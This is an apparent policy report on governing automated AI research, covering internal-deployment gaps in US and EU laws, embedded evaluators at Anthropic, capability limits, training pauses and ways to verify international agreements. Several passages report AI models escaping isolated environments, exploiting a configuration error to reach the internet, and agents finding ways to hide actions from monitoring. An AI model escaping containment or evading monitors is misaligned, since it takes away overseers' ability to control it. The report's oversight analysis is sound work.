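Anthropic reports figures on productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee its agents, but has proposed no thresholds at which they would trigger limits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that nobody has said which values would be too dangerous, and that the proposed monitoring tests mainly check whether automated systems catch sabotage rather than whether the people in charge understand the work. Defect counts also arrive late, because somebody has to find the defects first. Governments still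 have reason to start collecting the data now, because they need a record of ordinary values before they can choose a sensible threshold.

### What the laws require about internal use

Companies are free to stop reporting voluntary indicators. Several laws require some disclosure, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that these laws handle internal deployment poorly. Companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards and more powers than the versions they sell. An internal system might comply with any request, change the company's code or start a training run. It also has no outside users who could notice a problem.

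In the versions Kwon and Casper analysed, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, have nearly identical rules on internal use. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. For internal use, large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter.

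| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must register | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents | None |

Both laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains slightly and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it might be far more capable, although no single change seemed important. The next quarterly summary would not include the underlying test results, and neither law gives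 the state an independent way to check it.

Automation could also advance a lot in a quarter. At the recent pace of 5 percentage points a month, the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic would rise by 15 points between one summary and the next.

European law covers internal use more broadly. The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think AI used to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify for this exemption, though the boundary is untested. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must assess the riskiest general-purpose models throughout their development and use. They must reassess a model if, for example, it gains access to new tools that materially change what it can do.

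The company judges whether a change is material. It must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety policies and reports of any serious incidents.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code, training data and trained models, but they would need to know which company to ask. The bill would also ban deploying a system that breaks the rules, but this would have no effect on a system that its developer kept in-house.

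Closing these gaps could burden ordinary research, because the same internal model may be both a working tool and an experiment. Chan and colleagues would therefore reserve the strongest requirements for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or above some threshold of research ability. Lawmakers could also use the indicators above to define "extensive" use. For example, use might count as extensive once AI systems can start training runs without a person's approval.

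Regulators can sometimes obtain internal documents under older laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives, and that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Through such cases, regulators can compel companies to disclose information they might leave out of a voluntary report. But the cases start after something has gone wrong, and consumer protection laws might not cover a company that automates its research dangerously but is honest with its customers.

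### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside groups often tested a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company long before then. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about whether a company's monitoring covers all its systems. The point about timing is sound, although Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it is preparing to offer embedded evaluation.

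An embedded evaluator works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that was an early step towards this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks of misaligned agents.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic plans three levels of access.

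| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

METR has the third level. It can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report.

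Even METR's team cannot normally see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about model design because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Access to them could matter a great deal for assessing recursive self-improvement, because an evaluator who can't see a better design may find it hard to judge how much AI contributed to it or how much further it could go.

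Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

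The right to publish without approval partly answers this concern, because a company that dismissed a critical evaluator would have to explain itself in public. METR also wants private interviews with staff and prompt publication. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could go further and require accredited auditors or public bodies to assess systems before a company uses them internally. Companies have so far made a weaker promise, pledging in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

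In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on private tests, a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers therefore have to take some conclusions on trust, as with METR's study of Anthropic's pace. METR tries to mark where its own conclusions depend on such evidence.

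### Limits and pauses

Evaluators can warn that research is moving dangerously fast, but they may be unable to slow it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider several ways to slow research. Governments could make further development depend on adequate safeguards, such as reliable monitoring of automated research. They could also require companies to run some systems on networks without internet access, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

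Suppose a rule let a company's best model gain at most 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index every six months. If automated research produced a 20-point gain in three months, the company would have to spread that gain over 15 months, which would give everyone else another year to prepare.

A company would know a model's score on an index only after training it, so a limit based on that score would have to apply to how the company used the model, including in its own research. Otherwise the company could keep the model off the market and use it to build the next one. A limit based on one index could also miss a dangerous ability that the index didn't measure, such as skill at evading monitoring.

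Chan and colleagues also want governments, data-centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause particular research workloads. A well-designed pause could stop automated research while customers kept using the company's products. But the operator would need to distinguish an AI agent improving a training program from a customer using the same model to write ordinary software. The company's records could help if an outside evaluator had checked them beforehand.

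OpenAI has twice paused training without such rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the isolated environment where it was running. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

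The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to tighten its security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down. It also said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

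OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outside body with the power to approve the restart could have checked the repairs first.

The September pause shows that a leading company can stop its most important training at short notice and use the time well. It is weaker evidence that companies would stop because research was moving too fast. OpenAI paused both times because containment had failed, and a company can repair a security flaw within days. If the problem were that laws, vaccines or safety research had fallen behind, an 11-day pause would achieve little. At ten times today's pace, a company would make up the lost work in just over a day.

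Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay of 12 September, with embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan. Anthropic has now taken that step, but having evaluators observe research does not slow it. According to NDTV, AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development.

The usual objection to pausing, that rivals would catch up, is weak when the pause is short. Eleven days is less than a tenth of the four-month lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. But a company that paused for several months could lose its lead unless its rivals stopped too. Public opinion may make such a pause easier to propose, since 64 percent of American adults said in a poll cited by CBS News that AI was developing too fast.

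### Checking whether a rival has complied

Rivals are unlikely to stop for long unless each can check on the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify rules on large-scale AI, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. An inspector would have to check that a country's declared projects followed the rules and that it had no undeclared ones.

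The country would report which models, data and code a declared project had used, preferably without revealing their contents. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the work on computers that both sides trusted. If 5 percent of the parts were false and the inspectors repeated 50 parts, they would have about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one false part.

Inspectors could look for undeclared work at a known data centre by comparing the computing available with the computing its declared projects used. A data centre with 10,000 chips running constantly for 90 days provides 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared projects used only 16.2 million, the remaining 5.4 million would be enough to run 2,500 chips on a secret project for all 90 days. Inspectors could use power meters to estimate how busy the chips had been.

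Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could provide largely independent evidence.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
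| Sensors | Instruments measure signs of activity, such as power use | Some of the analysis is still an unsolved problem |
| Whistleblowing | Staff report violations confidentially | It depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence work | Agencies search for violations, including hidden data centres | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

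Several imperfect methods can work well together. If each of the six had an independent 40 percent chance of catching a violation, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would catch it. The real figure would be lower, because a government that could silence whistleblowers could probably also coach the people inspectors interviewed.

The methods that depend on people could start with little preparation. States could probably defeat the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to cheat. Baker and colleagues want governments, companies and foundations to fund pilot projects and have experts try to break the proposed systems.

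Even perfect verification cannot make up for a rule that is too narrow. If two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors might confirm that both had complied while automated researchers in each country went on finding better algorithms. An agreement about recursive self-improvement would also have to cover the chips that run automated researchers and their experiments. A workforce of millions of automated researchers would need enough chips for these verification methods to cover it, but a small project might not.

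Verification could itself be dangerous, because inspectors might steal a trained model, or whoever controlled the verification system might use it to shut down a competitor. Baker and colleagues propose reducing these dangers by examining data without revealing it, ignoring small-scale computing, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Rival states could take simpler steps before they can verify a treaty. Chan and colleagues suggest that these states share information about incidents, agree to report early warning signs, and make clear whether and how they would try to deter another country from rapidly expanding automated research. An agreed channel for reporting incidents could help a government tell an accident from an attack, for example if another country's AI agents broke into its networks.

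### Preparing governments and the public

Some preparations would be useful even if no agreement slowed AI down. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for sudden job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI systems. A good plan would specify who could order a company or data centre to stop a dangerous system and how they would reach the people able to stop it.

Officials can find gaps in such a plan by rehearsing it. In a war game about an intelligence explosion, one team might run an AI company whose models were improving unexpectedly fast, while others played its government and a foreign rival. The players would have to decide what to disclose and whether to pause without knowing what the others would do. Officials can learn from a game that two agencies each expect the other to act, though it can't predict how real leaders will behave.

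OpenAI has had its agents attack its own defences. It has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents since the July incident. Trump has announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI matters with the federal government and consult outside groups. Engadget describes it as aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation.

Governments could also use AI to work faster. An AI system might compare thousands of incident reports or find conflicts between a proposed emergency rule and existing law. But officials could come to depend on systems they can't check, or a leader could use obedient AI to escape the limits that human staff impose.

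Chan and colleagues propose extending AI tools beyond the executive branch. Legislatures and courts could have their own AI systems to examine what the government does, and citizens could use AI to detect and challenge unlawful decisions. Governments could publish the instructions their systems follow and require those systems to obey the law.

A government can also pay for defences that companies have little reason to develop. With an advance market commitment, it promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. If it promised to buy 10 million doses of a new treatment at $20 each, a successful developer could count on $200 million in sales, while the government would pay nothing if every attempt failed. Chan and colleagues suggest using such commitments, prizes, tax incentives and access to computing power to encourage safety research and beneficial uses of AI. They also recommend public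 funding for medical defences against biological attacks. These measures, and some of the plans for taxes and income support, would bring benefits even without an intelligence explosion.

### Where the measures stand

| Measure | Status | Binding or voluntary | Chief gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of automated research | Some companies publish a few | Voluntary | No agreed level that triggers a response |
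| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Binding | "Extensive" internal use has no definition, and nobody independently checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Binding | The same gaps, and no whistleblower protection in the version Kwon and Casper analysed |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | The Act is binding, but companies choose whether to sign the code | Detailed reports are due only for models on the market |
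| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Would be binding | No effective penalty for systems that stay inside a company |
| FTC inquiry | Subpoenas issued in October 2026 | Binding | Focuses on possible harm to consumers |
| Embedded evaluators | METR has employee-like access at Anthropic | Voluntary | The company chooses the evaluator and can require redactions |
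| White House accord | Signed by AI companies | Voluntary | A pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators does not by itself make them independent |
| Company pauses | OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and has resumed training | Voluntary | The company decides when it is safe to restart |
| Limits on capability growth and powers to pause research | Proposed | Would be binding | No agreed way to measure capability or identify research workloads |
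| Verification between rivals | Early research | Would depend on an agreement | Technical methods are unfinished and untested |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Proposed | Depends on the government | A plan is of little use if nobody has the authority to carry it out |
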